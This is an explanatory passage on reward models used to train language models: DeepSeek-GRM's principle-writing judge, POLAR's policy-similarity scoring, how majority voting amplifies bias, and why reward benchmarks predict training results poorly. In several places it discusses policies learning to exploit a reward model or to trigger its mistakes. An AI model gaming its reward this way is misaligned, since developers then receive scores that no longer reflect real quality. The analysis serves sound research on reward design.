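DeepSeek-GRM, which DeepSeek published in April 2025, is a generative reward model intended for requests of any kind. For each request, it writes the principles that a good response should follow, criticises the responses against those principles and scores them. Its judgments improve when it does this several times and combines the scores.

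Repeated sampling makes a model's verdicts more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only where the model is right more often than not. If each judgment of a pair is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of nine is right 73 per cent of the time. If each judgment is right only 45 per cent of the time, perhaps because the worse response is longer and the model is biased towards longer responses, a majority of nine is right only 38 per cent of the time, because voting strengthens the effect of the bias.

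POLAR (July 2025) first trains a model to recognise whether two responses come from the same policy. This requires no human judgments, because the trainer knows which policy wrote each response. Afterwards, the model scores a new response by how closely it resembles a reference response. The same procedure can score an answer to an arithmetic problem, using a reference that contains the right answer, or a letter, using a good letter as the reference.

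For the letter, this could work better than rewarding the probability of the stored text, because two letters by the same writer may recall different memories, and a model that has learned to recognise the writer could give both a high score. The danger, as with critics in inverse reinforcement learning, is that the model rewards a writer's habits rather than the quality of the writing, since the habits are often easier to recognise. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM, POLAR also needs a reference response for every prompt.

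With a single reward model, developers would not have to sort prompts by task, and the model could handle requests that mix several kinds of task. But it would also remove the safeguard of separate scoring. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. In a routed system, a policy that learns to exploit the reward model for letters still has to get its arithmetic right on math problems. If the same model scored both, the exploit might work on every task. DeepSeek still used rules and tests for checkable tasks in V4, more than a year after it published its general reward model.

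### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Developers usually compare reward models on collections of responses that people or programs have already ranked. Jia and colleagues' *Open Rubric System* scored 90.7 per cent on RewardBench 2, one of the best known of these collections, from June 2025. Such scores do not reliably predict how a policy trained on the reward will perform.

The responses in a benchmark often come from many different models and differ in obvious ways, while reinforcement learning compares one policy's responses to the same prompt. The critics in Wiliński and colleagues' work, for example, were much better at telling an expert's response from a model's than at choosing among one model's responses.

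A benchmark also counts a reward model's mistakes but doesn't test whether a policy could learn to cause them. The reward model with the higher score can therefore be worse for training, as happened with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker.

The alternative is to train a policy with each candidate reward and test the policy, as StepFun did when it compared its checkers over 450 steps. This measures what the developer cares about, but each comparison requires a training run, and for open-ended tasks someone still has to judge the policies by a standard other than their training reward.
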